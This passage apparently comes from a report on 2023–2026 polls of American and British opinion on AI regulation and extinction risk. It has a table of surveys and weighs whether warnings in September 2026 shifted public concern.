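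Support for rules on AI is high under almost any wording, and it doesn't depend on fear of extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 45% were concerned about the end of the human race, so at least 30% wanted more regulation without being concerned about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

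Nearly identical questions can give different results when different pollsters ask them. In a poll from 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. The AP-NORC figures in October were 64% and 8%. The table lists the main polls by date and quotes the distinctive words of each question where the pollster's wording is known.

| Date | Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
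|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% |
| 2023 | YouGov | Americans | Likelihood that AI will wipe out humanity | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Britons | First thought when AI comes up | 18% survival, 50% everyday life |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 US adults | Same concern question | 43% |
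| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 1,110 US adults | Same concern question | 36% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Americans | Same concern question | 43% |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 US citizens | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | Nuclear war first, 55% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | Americans | AI destroying humanity | 53% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 US citizens | Same concern question | 45% |
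| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | Americans | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI; top two issues | 27% likely; 6% name AI |
| 16 June–19 July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults | AI's impact on the US "over the next 10 years" | 39% negative, 18% positive |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico and Public First, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
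| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worry |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | Americans | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Published 8 October 2026 | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

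### Did the warnings of September 2026 change opinion?

Comparing results from different pollsters doesn't show whether Coxon and his colleagues changed public opinion. Setting YouGov's 45% against Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest that they frightened a quarter of the country. But the share who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 71% in May to 64% in another pollster's October survey, which would suggest that they calmed people down. Measuring a change in opinion requires the same pollster to ask similar people the same question before and after 8 September.

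Quinnipiac repeated one question. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its poll released on 30 March. This is a fair comparison, and it counts against any large change in how people feel about AI generally. But people can become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives. The polls were also six months apart, so concern could have fallen over the summer and risen again in September without the polls showing it.

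YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September, and its British arm reported growing worry during the week of the warnings in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The warnings may have contributed to these increases, but concern could have started rising well before Coxon's posts, and worry about AI's impact includes worry about jobs.

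The most suggestive figure is the 61% of liberals concerned about the end of humanity, because YouGov has asked that question since 2023. But the comparison covers three years, so it can't separate any change in September from earlier changes. A new national total would help only if the change were fairly large, because with two samples of about 1,100 people, a rise from 45% to 50% could easily be chance.

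Even a clear rise could have several causes. The Hugging Face attack had been public since July and had alarmed focus groups that summer. Fear of job losses was also growing. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, and among adults under 30 the figure rose from 62% to 75%. As early as March, 70% had told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that advances in AI would probably reduce job opportunities. The midterm campaign also made data centres an issue in major races, and Trump's public disagreement with the warnings gave voters a partisan reason to take a side.

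Annenberg's panel survey offers the best way to separate some of these causes because researchers go back to the same people. 1,241 people answered both the first wave, from 17 February to 20 March, and the second, from 16 June to 19 July. Between the two, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to data centres was therefore growing fast before Coxon resigned, without making people gloomier about AI as a whole.

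Another wave with the same questions could show who changed their minds after July, and whether the people who turned against AI were the ones who had already turned against data centres. Neither of the first two waves asked about extinction, so repeating their questions wouldn't show whether these people had come to believe in an AI catastrophe.
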